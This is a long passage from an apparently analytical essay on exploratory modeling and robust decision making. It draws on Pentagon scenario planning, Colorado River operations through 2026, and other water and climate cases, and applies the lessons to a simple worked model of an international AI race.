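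*Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016), an independent assessment requested by Congress, explains how the department's planning scenarios narrowed at each stage. The policy office's scenarios described many uncertainties and dilemmas. The Joint Staff then had to choose one path to write a plan, and the Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) had to fill in many more details. Changing an important assumption meant writing and coordinating a new plan and new data, so the starting points "became end points", and the services sometimes treated them as specifications for the forces they should build.

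The worked model shows how this can mislead even when everyone cooperates. Suppose several departments agree to start from r = 0.8 for the chance that the rival reciprocates and h = 0.5 for the harm if it wins. Slowing then has an expected loss of 0.1 and racing one of 0.3, so every department would conclude that slowing is better, and they could easily compare their work. But unless somebody varied r, none would discover that racing becomes the better choice once r falls below 0.4.

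CAPE disbanded its campaign-modeling group in 2011. Davis interviewed more than 30 current and former officials and analysts and found them sharply divided about the decision. Critics of SSA said that a scenario and its analysis could take 18 months, and that the results depended on too many buried settings for anyone to understand. When senior officials asked about a result, briefers sometimes answered that the model had produced it. Defenders replied that the services had lost their common data and that the 2014 strategy review was based on too little analysis. Both sides agreed that SSA had helped the services understand one another and that it handled uncertainty poorly, but they disagreed about how serious this weakness was.

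Davis concluded that restoring the old models would be a mistake. He proposed a new process in which each type of war would have a "spanning set", a group of simple test cases that strain the force in different ways. One worst case isn't enough, because a war that is harder in one respect is often easier in another. An enemy that attacks with little warning, for example, will have had less time to mobilize. Analysts would use simple models to map where the planned force would probably succeed, where it would probably fail and where the result was uncertain, then study selected cases in detail.

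He gave a good reason for making the cases explicit. During the Cold War, budgets were large enough for the services to buy some capabilities just in case. With tighter budgets, they were more likely to cut anything the official scenarios didn't require, so if the scenarios left out a case, the force could lack the capabilities to handle it.

Davis advocated exploratory analysis, which SSA hadn't used, and he describes his ratings of SSA as subjective. His diagnosis is still fairly credible because he recorded the views of SSA's defenders and because the auditors later reached similar conclusions.

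### Why was there so little exploration?

GAO reported that the lists of units CAPE was supposed to provide had taken one to two years to build and approve for a single scenario. By September 2018 none was available for any of the threats. The Joint Staff had stopped producing war plans for SSA in 2015, and it retired the existing ones in March 2018 because they were out of date or didn't fit the new defense strategy. The services kept using the old plans and adapted them to their own needs, so their results were no longer comparable, although SSA had been created to make them comparable.

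Slow models clearly made exploration harder, but they don't seem to fully explain why the services did so little of it. In 2012 CAPE stopped building its detailed lists, which had been the slowest part of the process, yet six years later the services were still doing little to test their main assumptions through SSA. This evidence is imperfect because some of the detail moved into the Joint Staff's plans and slowed those down too.

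The approved scenarios caused trouble mainly because people studied only those scenarios. A secretary needs a common starting point to compare a Navy study with an Air Force one, and Davis thought the Pentagon should keep baselines but insist on variations. Three scenarios that the policy office updated in 2018 included suggested factors to vary, but the guidance only encouraged the services to vary them. Officials told GAO that the services were unlikely to do so without specific direction.

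The services' interests explain this reluctance better. An Air Force study that found conditions in which fighters were less useful could give the secretary a reason to buy fewer of them. Officials from both the services and the central offices told GAO that the services were reluctant to conduct or share such studies because they feared putting their forces at risk. Central officials also said that the services had used their role in SSA to write their favored forces into the common starting points. This second claim deserves more caution because it came only from the offices that oversee the services, and the Pentagon complained that parts of GAO's report reflected the perspectives of particular organizations.

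If that claim is right, it bears on the worry about hidden priors. SSA put its assumptions in writing and had several offices review them, but the services helped write assumptions that would be used to judge their own budgets. All four services also tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for war, even though they were reporting readiness problems that would take years to fix. Anyone can test such an assumption by simulating the same war with a less prepared force, but GAO found that certain questionable assumptions had not been tested this way as part of SSA.

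The services could do this kind of analysis when ordered to. The Air Force examined how different rates of buying F-35 fighters, along with spending on munitions and base defense, would affect risk. It found that it could reduce risk by holding the rate of F-35 purchases steady, rather than raising it, and spending the savings on munitions. This was an ordinary sensitivity analysis on a fairly narrow question, and GAO doesn't report whether the Air Force acted on it. But it is a useful example of a service questioning one of its own major purchases after varying its assumptions.

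Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, blamed senior leaders for not forcing a serious debate about priorities. Such a debate would produce winners and losers, she told Inside Defense in *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, whereas "right now, everybody wins." She said the three offices that led SSA had retreated to working separately instead.

Service officials offered a less cynical explanation. They had few analysts, and most of each year's budget was already committed to personnel, existing forces and contracts. If a study could change only a small part of the budget, there was little reason to spend staff time on radical alternatives. An internal Pentagon memorandum from 2016 partly supports them. It attributed the large shifts in spending since the Cold War to wars and major budget cuts, not SSA, so a better method alone wouldn't have produced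 such shifts.

Secrecy made these problems worse, and officials described classification as a growing obstacle to sharing analyses across the department. It also limits what outsiders can conclude, because GAO left the specific problematic assumptions out of its public report. Some exploratory studies may have influenced secret decisions, so the shortage of public examples is only weak evidence that the methods had no effect. But secrecy can't explain why a service would fail to test its own assumptions with its own data.

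The services' interests and the lack of firm orders seem to be the main reasons. Everyone could cite slow models as a respectable excuse, and tight budgets reduced what anyone could gain by trying.

### New rules since 2019

The Pentagon accepted GAO's three recommendations, which were to update the common starting points, require the services to explore alternatives, and find a way to compare competing analyses. It also asked GAO to acknowledge that SSA had been badly implemented but wasn't fundamentally unsound. The services, it said, routinely ran sensitivity analyses for internal use. GAO replied that important assumptions remained untested. If the services were testing assumptions privately, that would fit the explanation that they were unwilling to share unwelcome results.

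In an April 2021 memorandum, the deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of an Analysis Working Group to guide the department's analysis. A second memorandum, in February 2022, set standards for studies that support major decisions. At least one case must use the common starting point, and other cases are expected to depart from it. Analysts must examine multiple variations, offer more than one option and state their key assumptions. They must also test how the results change if a new technology performs better or worse than expected. The working group can independently assess any analysis behind a proposal that goes to the secretary or deputy secretary.

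These rules address the main faults that Davis and GAO had identified. They keep a shared baseline for comparison, require variations and give someone outside the services the power to check the work. But analysts still choose which variations to run, so a service could satisfy the rules with several cases that all favor its program, unless the working group noticed and objected.

GAO now lists all three recommendations as implemented, but as evidence it cites mostly the two memorandums and some updated scenarios. It adds that keeping the scenarios and data current will require sustained attention. There is reason for caution, because Pentagon leaders had already called for broader analysis in 2001, 2014 and 2016.

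### Did the method fail, or did nobody use it?

SSA relied on detailed models run on a few approved cases, which Bankes and Davis had warned against, so its record isn't evidence that exploratory modeling gives bad advice. The complaints that Davis and GAO collected were mostly that the analysis was slow, opaque and too narrow. Neither account describes a force that planners chose for its robustness and that then performed badly.

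There isn't much evidence of success either. Davis's exploration of regional wars revealed weaknesses that the standard scenarios had hidden, and he says the 1997 review used some of his ideas. The munitions study showed that RDM could be used on a real planning problem. None of this shows that the methods led the Pentagon to buy a better force, which would be hard to prove unless a war tested it.

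The limited uptake is also partly due to a practical weakness in exploratory modeling, even if its logic is sound. The method depends on people looking for conditions in which their preferred strategy fails and then telling others what they found. In the Pentagon, the people with the data and staff to do this were often the ones with the most to lose, so the method could work only if they were candid or a superior compelled them to be.

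## What has become of these methods in climate and water policy?

Water planners have used exploratory modeling more openly than the Pentagon has, and outsiders can read many of their studies. They also have some advantages over war planners. Engineers can check models of rivers and floods against measurements, and water planners don't face an enemy looking for weak points in their plans. In emissions policy, governments still rely heavily on forecasts and on models that search for the cheapest way to meet a target. The record only partly supports the conclusion that the methods suit local adaptation to climate change but not national or global decisions. The Colorado River best shows why, because planners there have used the methods in two large studies since 2012, with the same quarreling parties.

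### The warnings of 2012

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divides its water between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, runs the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. Planners measure the water in acre-feet, and one acre-foot supplies about three households for a year.

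In 2012 the bureau and the seven states finished the Basin Study, which covered supply and demand up to 2060. RAND did the RDM analysis. The team drew 1,959 possible sequences of river flow from the historical record, tree rings and climate models. Combining these with six demand projections and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate gave 23,508 futures.

RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013) describes the dangerous conditions. Lake Mead was likely to drop below 1,000 feet if the river's long-term average flow was under 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged under 13 million. The Upper Basin was likely to deliver too little water downstream if the long-term average was below 13.8 million and the driest eight years averaged below 11.2 million. The flows that endangered Lake Mead were within the historical record, at its dry end.

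The public and interested organizations submitted more than 150 ideas for closing the gap between supply and demand, and the team built four portfolios from them. One favored reliability, and another favored low energy use and a healthier river. A third included every option from both, and the fourth included only the options they shared. All four made failures less frequent, but none removed the danger in the driest futures. The study did not choose among the portfolios. The bureau and the states followed it with working groups on conservation and river health.

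The study's warning about Lake Mead was sound, and the drought it described had in effect already begun. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year. Water users responded, including with drought plans in 2019. But the Bureau of Reclamation concedes in its final environmental review, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), that two decades of action have not been robust enough to stop the reservoirs from falling. Getting people to give up enough water to prevent the system from failing has proved much harder than finding the conditions in which it fails.

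### A public tool and 1,200 futures

The reservoirs' operating rules, adopted in 2007, expire at the end of 2026. To compare possible replacements, the Bureau of Reclamation used what it calls decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), a family of methods that includes RDM. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of the draft review published in January, says that scientists expect a drier river but don't agree on how likely any particular amount of drying is.

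The bureau tested each set of rules in 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060, each combining one of 400 sequences of river flow with one of three starting levels for the reservoirs. It measured robustness as the share of futures in which the rules met a stated goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. The dam can't generate electricity below 3,490 feet. With experts from other agencies, the bureau ran more than 100 such analyses, covering 17 subjects from water deliveries to fish and air quality.

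It then used the PRIM algorithm to find when each option failed, testing one measure of river flow at a time to keep the results easy to understand. Under the Supply Driven option, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. Readers can compare that threshold with the historical record without accepting anyone's probabilities. The worst ten years on record averaged 11.8 million, so this option will probably fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

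Robustness scores depend on the mix of futures, as Quinn and colleagues found upstream. This threshold, like the boundary in the worked model, should depend on the mix much less, but it could still move somewhat. The bureau set it where about 90 per cent of the futures on the wetter side met the goal, and that percentage also depends on the mix.

The bureau also put its simulation model online in November 2023. Martin (2024) lists three aims for the tool, including a common platform where everyone can explore strategies on an equal basis. Users can combine different rules for releasing and delivering water and test the result against their own standards of success. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* page, the tool offers more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions. Strategies are anonymous, so a state's engineers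 could try a concession without appearing to offer it.

By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The bureau reports that the tool did much to shape the rules for shortages and Lake Powell releases in one of the draft's main options, and that it helped federal agencies set the goals behind another. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most exploratory studies, though it comes from the agency that built the tool. The counts don't show how many users were negotiators, and anonymity makes that hard to find out.

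### Praise for the method, complaints about the inputs

People who disagreed about much else liked the method itself. Castle, Fleck and colleagues, who are independent river scholars, told the bureau they were especially impressed by its treatment of deep uncertainty. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups welcomed the end of plans that counted on the river recovering soon. The City of Phoenix (2026), which gets 40 per cent of its supply from the river, called the approach a fundamental advance and said it should continue.

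Phoenix then objected to nearly everything the bureau had put into the analysis, and summed up the draft as "a technically sophisticated framework for documenting" a crisis. The city complained that the bureau gave no analytical basis for many of its thresholds of success, and that under some of them dangerous disruption to city supplies would be acceptable. By the city's reading, all five options often failed to meet even these lenient thresholds. The economic analysis left out cities and industry, and so covered less than 1 per cent of Arizona's economy. The bureau had also declined to examine what would happen if a reservoir fell too low for water to pass the dam, saying it couldn't predict how the government would respond.

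Phoenix has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its complaints are specific enough for others to check. It could make them because the bureau had published its thresholds and results. Its objection to the thresholds is also fair in principle, since a robustness score means little to people who would regard the stated goal as a disaster.

The Arizona Department of Water Resources (2026) objected to the draft's projections of growth in the Upper Basin, calling them flawed and biased. The online tool let demand vary, but the bureau defined the draft's 1,200 futures only by river flow and starting storage. It therefore explored the uncertainty the states had least reason to fight over, since nobody controls the rain, and held demand fixed even though their interests in it were opposed. Varying demand widely in the main analysis could have shown Arizona and the Upper Basin how much the results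 depended on it, though it would not have ended the argument.

### Where do the rules and the talks stand?

The seven states missed a federal deadline in February 2026 and still had no agreement when the bureau published its final review in July. Lower Basin states had offered to take less water, but Upper Basin states offered no new cuts, arguing that they already live with less snowmelt and must send a fixed amount downstream. According to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026), neither side moved much in months of meetings.

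The bureau had meant to adopt detailed rules for about 20 years. Instead it added a new option to the final review, a ten-year framework under which it will write new rules every two years. The framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin, or 40 per cent of its normal supply, and voluntary savings of up to 200,000 in the Upper Basin. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum approved it on 21 August, along with the first set of rules, as the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) gives these allocations for 2027 and 2028:

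| State | Normal supply (million acre-feet a year) | 2027 and 2028 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.80 | 2.04 | 27% |
| California | 4.40 | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.30 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Lower Basin | 7.50 | 6.25 | 17% |

The three states must also conserve at least another 700,000 acre-feet.

This framework has the features that RDM's advocates recommend in an adaptive plan, with fixed limits, regular reviews and room to respond to new information. But the bureau said it chose the shorter term because the states had not agreed. Because the framework leaves the rules for later, the bureau could test it only by assuming what those rules might be. The breadth of the analysis also had a legal purpose as well as a scientific one. John Berggren, who helped write parts of another option, told Aspen Journalism that the bureau had wanted a wide range of options in the draft so that the review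 would cover whatever it eventually decided.

Nevada sued on 24 August, claiming among other things that the Interior Department had failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. Arizona moved to join the case in October. The Upper Basin governors were milder. In a statement quoted in KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026), they said the framework was not a final solution but would let the river function while talks continued. By then Lake Mead and Lake Powell together held less water than at any time since 1957. In mid-October Lake Mead was 27 per cent full and Lake Powell 22 per cent, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*.

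The Lower Basin states have been working on a separate deal to spread the cuts among themselves, because the legal order of priority would put most of the cuts on Arizona. The deal stalled inside California, which has to give up 440,000 acre-feet. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had expected to give up half of that and farm districts to give up the rest. A Metropolitan manager says in KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) that the farm districts had not accepted an offer of payment, and that his agency might have to give up nearly all of the water itself.

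The three states sent the federal government a draft in late November without settling which California agencies would take less water. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, was not part of the deal. The deal is supposed to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Arizona's legislature has not yet approved it. There is still no agreement among all seven states.

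### What shared analysis could not settle

Testing more futures won't help analysts find a strategy that every party prefers if none exists. In the worked model of an AI race, one state chooses and counts only its own losses, but on the Colorado River, water that one basin keeps is often water that the other loses. Suppose the two basins together have to cut their use by 2 million acre-feet. However much water the river carries, the first basin would rather split the cut evenly than take 1.5 million of it, and the second would rather the first took 1.5 million.

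Both sides might still prefer a compromise to a long court case. Suppose litigation would cost each side as much as losing 0.3 million acre-feet. If each expects a court to split the cuts evenly, each would accept a cut of up to 1.3 million to avoid the case, so many deals are possible. But if each expects to win and to have to cut only 0.5 million, neither will accept more than 0.8 million. Together they would then give up at most 1.6 million of the 2 million needed, so no deal is possible even though they agree completely about the river.

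Arizona's officials believe that the upstream states are violating the 1922 Colorado River Compact, and the upstream states believe the law protects them from mandatory cuts. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges in its final review that the parties disagree about how much water Lake Powell is legally required to release, but none of the review's 1,200 futures represents a court ruling on that question. James Eklund, formerly Colorado's chief negotiator, told KJZZ that a Supreme Court case over the Compact could last more than two decades and still leave the states without a plan for sharing the water.

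The common model may have helped with the part of the problem it covers. John Entsminger, Nevada's lead negotiator, said in the autumn that the states had reached significant agreements on how to operate the system and were perhaps 70 per cent of the way to a deal. He did not credit the bureau's analysis, and nobody can tell how far the states would have got without it. *Years of Colorado River talks failed to produce a deal* (Cohen, 2026) reports growing doubts about the states' habit of negotiating behind closed doors. Although anyone with a web browser could test a plan for Lake Powell, the states bargained in private over who would bear the burden of it.

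### Louisiana, the Netherlands and Africa

Louisiana has gone further in turning analysis into construction. The state is losing land to the sea, and for its 2012 coastal master plan, RAND built a planning tool that compared hundreds of possible levees, marsh restorations and river diversions. The state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority chose 109 of them, at a cost of $50 billion over 50 years, and the legislature approved the plan. The state has since revised it twice, with 124 projects in 2017 and 77 in 2023.

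Only two main environmental scenarios guided the choice of projects in 2012, far fewer than the Colorado study used. The plan has also proved vulnerable to politics. In July 2025 the state canceled its best-known restoration project, a diversion of the Mississippi into the marshes south of New Orleans costing about 3 billion dollars, after construction had begun. Rising costs, harm to fisheries and a new governor's opposition all contributed. Scenarios that vary sea level and storms do not test whether a plan would survive a change of governor.

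The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans for floods and droughts across a whole country, is a counterexample to the idea that the methods work only locally. Its planners use four scenarios that combine faster or slower climate change with higher or lower economic growth. They lay out measures as pathways, noting the conditions under which each measure would stop working and what could replace it. The government adopted five national "delta decisions" on this basis in 2014 and reviews them every six years. It pays for the work from a dedicated fund of roughly a billion euros a year.

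Yet one of the most important Dutch choices relied on probabilities. Under a law in force since 2017, by 2050 nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of dying in a flood. Officials used risk calculations and cost-benefit analysis to set the standards for individual dikes. The scenarios and pathways mainly helped them decide when to act and which options to keep open. That division seems sensible, since engineers can estimate the strength of a dike far better than the climate of 2100.

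The World Bank's *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure* (2015) examined planned dams, irrigation and power systems in seven large river basins. If governments built for the past climate, a dry future would cut hydropower revenue by 5 to 60 per cent, depending on the basin, while a wet one would mean missing extra revenue worth 15 to 130 per cent of the original amount. Because preparing for only one of these futures could be expensive, the study looked for designs that limited regret in both. It led the Bank and its African partners to set up a facility to advise governments on individual projects, though each government still has to decide what to build.

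### Why is emissions policy different?

RAND's researchers applied these methods to emissions almost from the start. Robalino and Lempert studied carbon taxes and technology subsidies by simulating many households and firms that differed in their expectations and their willingness to try something new. When buyers differ in these ways, the early ones make a technology cheaper and better known. A subsidy can encourage those early purchases, while a tax alone may not.

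No government appears to have combined a carbon tax with clean energy subsidies because of that study. The United States adopted large subsidies in 2022 without a national carbon tax, then cut back many of them in 2025. The study could show which combination of policies would work better in each future, but it did not model the possibility that a legislature would pass only half of the package and later repeal it.

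Officials have mostly continued to ask for a best estimate. In 2023 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at 190 dollars, with alternatives of 120 and 340 dollars for higher and lower discount rates. An agency that has to put a price into a cost-benefit calculation will usually pick the middle figure. Exploratory modeling shows the conditions in which different policies do well, but it doesn't supply that price.

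The IPCC has recognized robust methods but has not built its emission scenarios around them. Its 2014 report on mitigation discussed robust decision making as one of several ways to choose under uncertainty, and its 2022 report on adaptation included a box on decisions under deep uncertainty. But the emission pathways in its mitigation reports still come mostly from models that minimize cost, and the set of pathways has the gaps that Nappo described.

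Workman and colleagues (2020) criticized this reliance on cost-minimizing models in *Decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty*. Many pathways to strict temperature targets depend on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a technique hardly anyone has used on a large scale. Workman and colleagues found that several features of the models favor it over other strategies. They thought the larger mistake was to treat a model's cheapest pathway as an objective goal for policy. They proposed using the principles of RDM instead, with modelers and policymakers revising their work together and people with different values taking part.

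Governments can use these methods to test emissions plans. RAND and the University of Costa Rica tested Costa Rica's plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 in more than 3,000 futures. They estimated a net benefit of about 41 billion dollars under their baseline assumptions and found that benefits exceeded costs in most of the other futures. The government launched the plan in 2019 and the team published its results in 2020, so the analysis could strengthen the case for the plan and identify threats to it, but it didn't determine the goal.

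### Who says that the methods work?

Most accounts of success come from people who helped build the methods or the projects. RAND described its own work on the Colorado River and in Louisiana. Researchers who developed the pathways approach also worked on Dutch water policy, and the World Bank published the African study. The Bureau of Reclamation evaluated its own online tool and assumed from its steady use that many people had learned something valuable. These authors know the cases best and often admit weaknesses, but they have little reason to look for projects where the methods made no difference.

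None of the cases shows what officials would have decided without these methods. Louisiana would surely have built levees without RAND's tool, and the Dutch were improving their dikes long before planners used the term "deep uncertainty." A better test would give two teams the same problem, let only one use RDM, and compare their plans before anyone knew how either would turn out, but agencies rarely pay to plan the same thing twice.

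Reviews of the field give reason for modest expectations even in climate adaptation. In *Barriers and opportunities for robust decision making approaches*, Bhave and colleagues (2016) found few applications in developing countries. They named four obstacles: heavy demands for data, a shortage of examples from actual decisions, limited usefulness for surprise events, and a lack of money and skilled people. The shortage of examples can perpetuate itself, because officials who want proof that the method works will wait for others to try it first.

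The Colorado review had more money and data than most developing countries could provide, and its readers still had a great deal to get through. The Central Utah Water Conservancy District complained of having 45 days to study 900 pages and over 1,000 more of appendices. The bureau had spent years preparing people through webinars, the online tool and three to six meetings on each subject, which a smaller agency could hardly do.

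### What do the successes have in common?

The cases suggest that geographical scale matters less than who can decide and what they have to decide with:

| Decision | Who can decide? | Models of the physical system | Repeated rounds | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's coast | One state authority, with the legislature | Storms, floods and land loss | Every five or six years | Projects built, one major one canceled |
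| Dutch flood protection | National government | Rivers, dikes and sea level | Reviews every six years | National decisions and dedicated funding |
| Running Lakes Powell and Mead | Interior Secretary | River flow and reservoirs | Every two years until 2036 | Rules adopted, lawsuit pending |
| Dividing the Colorado among seven states | No single body in practice | The same | Years of talks | No agreement |
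| Global emissions | Nobody | Climate well understood, economy much less so | New national pledges every five years | Cost-minimizing scenarios still dominate |

An agency with clear responsibility can act on a list of weaknesses without first persuading everyone who stands to lose. It also bears the consequences of its decisions, which gives it some reason to look for failures before they happen. Opponents can test their claims against good physical models. Over repeated rounds, planners can correct a range that proved too narrow or add a factor they had missed, so they need less foresight at the beginning.

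The two Colorado rows show how much the first condition matters. Both decisions concern the same river and can use the same model, but only the Interior Secretary could act without the others' consent. As the lawsuits show, the losers may still contest a decision made with that authority.

These conditions would help almost any kind of planning, so it is hard to tell how much the methods contributed. An agency with money, authority, sound models and a chance to correct its mistakes would probably do fairly well with a few conventional scenarios. The strongest evidence that the methods add something is the specific warning that a conventional forecast might have missed, such as the ten-year flow below which one set of Colorado rules fails. The states had that figure in January 2026 but still had not reached an agreement by December.

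## Does stating assumptions openly make them contestable, and would it in an AI race?

Defenders of exploratory modeling mostly accept that analysts have to choose ranges, models and robustness measures. Their main reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the method states these choices openly, so other people can dispute them. But Armstrong and colleagues also published the assumptions of their race model, and readers still had trouble knowing how much the results depended on them. Whether the reply works depends on what it takes to dispute an assumption in practice.

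### Agreeing on a decision but not on the facts

Robert Lempert has argued for this reply at length. In 2019 he called conventional decision analysis an "agree-on-assumptions" approach and RDM an "agree-on-decisions" one. He thinks that when a policy is based on a forecast, its opponents are tempted to attack the forecast and ignore the policy, which may be sounder. In RDM, the ensemble can include futures that fit each side's view of the world, so nobody has to give up their view to take part.

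Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) stresses model pluralism, the use of several models with different assumptions. He argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when even experts are sure to be surprised, and that working out solutions together could repair the relationship between experts, decision-makers and the public. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he urges experts to stop asking what will happen and instead help find policies that turn out well whatever happens. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds that experts can build trust by being honest about uncertainty. The evidence for that is thin. Three-quarters of participants in the fourth Inland Empire workshop became more confident in the water planners, but the survey can't show whether a plain forecast would have reassured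 them as much.

The worked model illustrates what Lempert has in mind. One official puts r, the chance that the rival reciprocates, at 0.5 and h, the harm if the rival wins, at 0.9. If the only options are racing and slowing, this official should race, because the expected loss is 0.3 from racing and 0.45 from slowing. A colleague who puts both r and h at 0.8 should slow, with an expected loss of 0.16. Both would do better with the inspection agreement, which adds a loss of 0.05 but halves the chance that the rival keeps racing. Its expected loss is 0.275 by the first official's estimates and 0.13 by the colleague's, so they can support the same policy while still disagreeing about the rival.

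The two officials still have to agree roughly on how well inspections work. If inspections cut the chance of continued racing by only 40 per cent, the first official's loss from the agreement rises to 0.32, so that official prefers racing again, while the colleague still prefers the agreement. People can therefore leave some disputes unsettled, but which ones they can leave depends on the options available.

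Sometimes the parties disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, used the hypothetical Lake Problem to show how RDM might help in such cases. In an AI race, one side may see a contest between governments, while another sees a few companies endangering everyone else. These views would be much harder to reconcile than differing views of a hypothetical lake.

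Lempert draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can agree that one available option is better than another without agreeing on what a perfectly just society looks like. On this view, a fair debate requires people to explain their reasoning, revisit earlier choices and take seriously the views of those outside their own group. These standards are sensible, but using a model doesn't ensure that anyone follows them. Lempert also acknowledges that researchers don't yet know when repeated rounds of analysis lead to the same answer however people first framed the problem. If the first framing influences the result, whoever writes it has an advantage that stating assumptions openly later may not remove.

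### What it takes to dispute an assumption

An assumption is contestable in a useful sense if the analyst has written it down, outsiders can find it, change it and rerun the model, and a good challenge can alter the decision. A study can meet only some of these conditions. The Pentagon, for example, wrote down the assumptions of its shared scenarios, but the services rarely tested them.

Assumptions are easy to find in a short game-theoretic model. A reader with some mathematics can go through the Armstrong model in an afternoon and notice its assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Changing that rule takes algebra but no special software, yet Emery-Xu and colleagues published their replacement ten years after the original paper. An openly stated assumption can stand for a long time before anyone with the necessary skill thinks it worth changing.

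In a large ensemble, the analysts may list everything they varied, but the list quickly becomes long. For each uncertain input, a reader has to check both ends of the range and how the runs are spread between them. Each pair of inputs also involves a choice about whether they are independent:

| Uncertain inputs | Ends of ranges | Spreads | Pairs of inputs | Total choices | Time to check at five minutes each |
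|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the worked model) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 35 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 75 | About 6 hours |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 435 | 525 | About 44 hours |

The model in Robalino and Lempert's climate study had 30 uncertain inputs. A reader could skip many pairs of inputs that obviously have little to do with each other, and sensitivity analysis can help identify the inputs that matter most. But Quinn and colleagues' work on the Colorado River suggests that the resulting ranking depends partly on the ranges chosen. The table also leaves out the equations, which may matter more than any of the numbers.

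The ensemble has an advantage once a reader has found a questionable assumption. Someone who doubts part of a short model has to work out what would follow from changing it. With an ensemble, they can often discard or reweight some of the stored runs instead, if the analysts have released them.

Analysts can also challenge their own conclusions. Robalino and Lempert based their conclusions on only a few of the 30 inputs, then used an algorithm to search the others for futures that would overturn those conclusions. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good practice and spares outsiders some work, but the search covered only inputs they had already put in the model.

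### Who chose the frame?

People can also dispute how the analysts drew up the list. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis from a model's inputs to the whole process of making and using the model. The title refers to elites who used Latin to confuse people, as they think some modelers now use mathematics. Under the seven rules of sensitivity auditing, reviewers look for unstated assumptions, watch for misleading claims about uncertainty, and ask whether the analysis answers the right question. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals, agencies and regulators could require modelers to discuss their purpose and funding as well as their data.

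Saltelli and colleagues give an example from the Netherlands. In 2000 the Dutch Health Council reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukemia and living near overhead power lines. A ministry then asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110. Researchers who later analyzed the calculation found 35 assumptions, some of which the institute had not stated.

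Experts, including some from the institute, then ranked the assumptions. The ones they expected to affect the answer most also had the weakest support. The most troublesome were hidden in figures the institute had taken from other fields for its calculation. The same could easily happen in an AI race study. An analyst who took a doubling time from METR would also rely on METR's choice of tasks and its estimates of how long people need for them, but neither would appear among the study's ranges.

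Auditors also ask who stands to lose from a decision and whether the analysis considers them. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) treats this as part of doing "the right sums". The worked model does badly on this question because it counts only one state's losses. Consider a bystander country that fears a catastrophe but doesn't care which rival wins, and suppose the rival's system would be as dangerous as the state's. The bystander's expected loss is 0.3 if the state races and 0.3 × (1 − r) if it slows, which is lower whenever the rival might reciprocate. The bystander therefore never has a reason to want the state to race, whatever the value of h. Running more values of r and h would not reveal this, since the analyst left the bystander out before choosing any ranges.

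An audit can't uncover every assumption. *On Elephants and Octopuses* discusses what the philosopher John calls "as-if" value judgments, which experts build into their methods without being aware of them. It also describes his proposal to consult several groups of experts, each with a partial view. This may help one group notice what another takes for granted. Lo Piano and colleagues point out a more ordinary problem, which is that building a model can take so long that the modelers lose track of its assumptions. They also warn that larger models carry more authority and discourage criticism. A huge ensemble could therefore be harder to challenge than a short model, even if its analysts published everything.

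Openness can also help people who want to prevent a decision. Lo Piano and colleagues note that interested parties sometimes exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment. An ensemble gives them many futures to cite. In the original worked model, the inspection agreement has a higher loss than racing in about 15 per cent of futures, and an AI company that opposed inspections could truthfully present any of these as a failure of the agreement. Officials could reply by asking how plausible that future is and how the alternatives would do in it, but arguing about this takes time, which may suit someone who only wants delay.

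### What people have tried on AI

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full exploratory study of an AI race. Companies or governments may have done one privately, but outsiders can't dispute a study they don't know about.

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a 2023 series of forum articles, introduced the methods to AI governance researchers. The series favors combining agent-based models, in which simulated governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, with a computer search for policies that do well on several aims at once. It outlines two such models, one of fairness in AI systems and one of existential risk, but describes both outlines as rough and preliminary.

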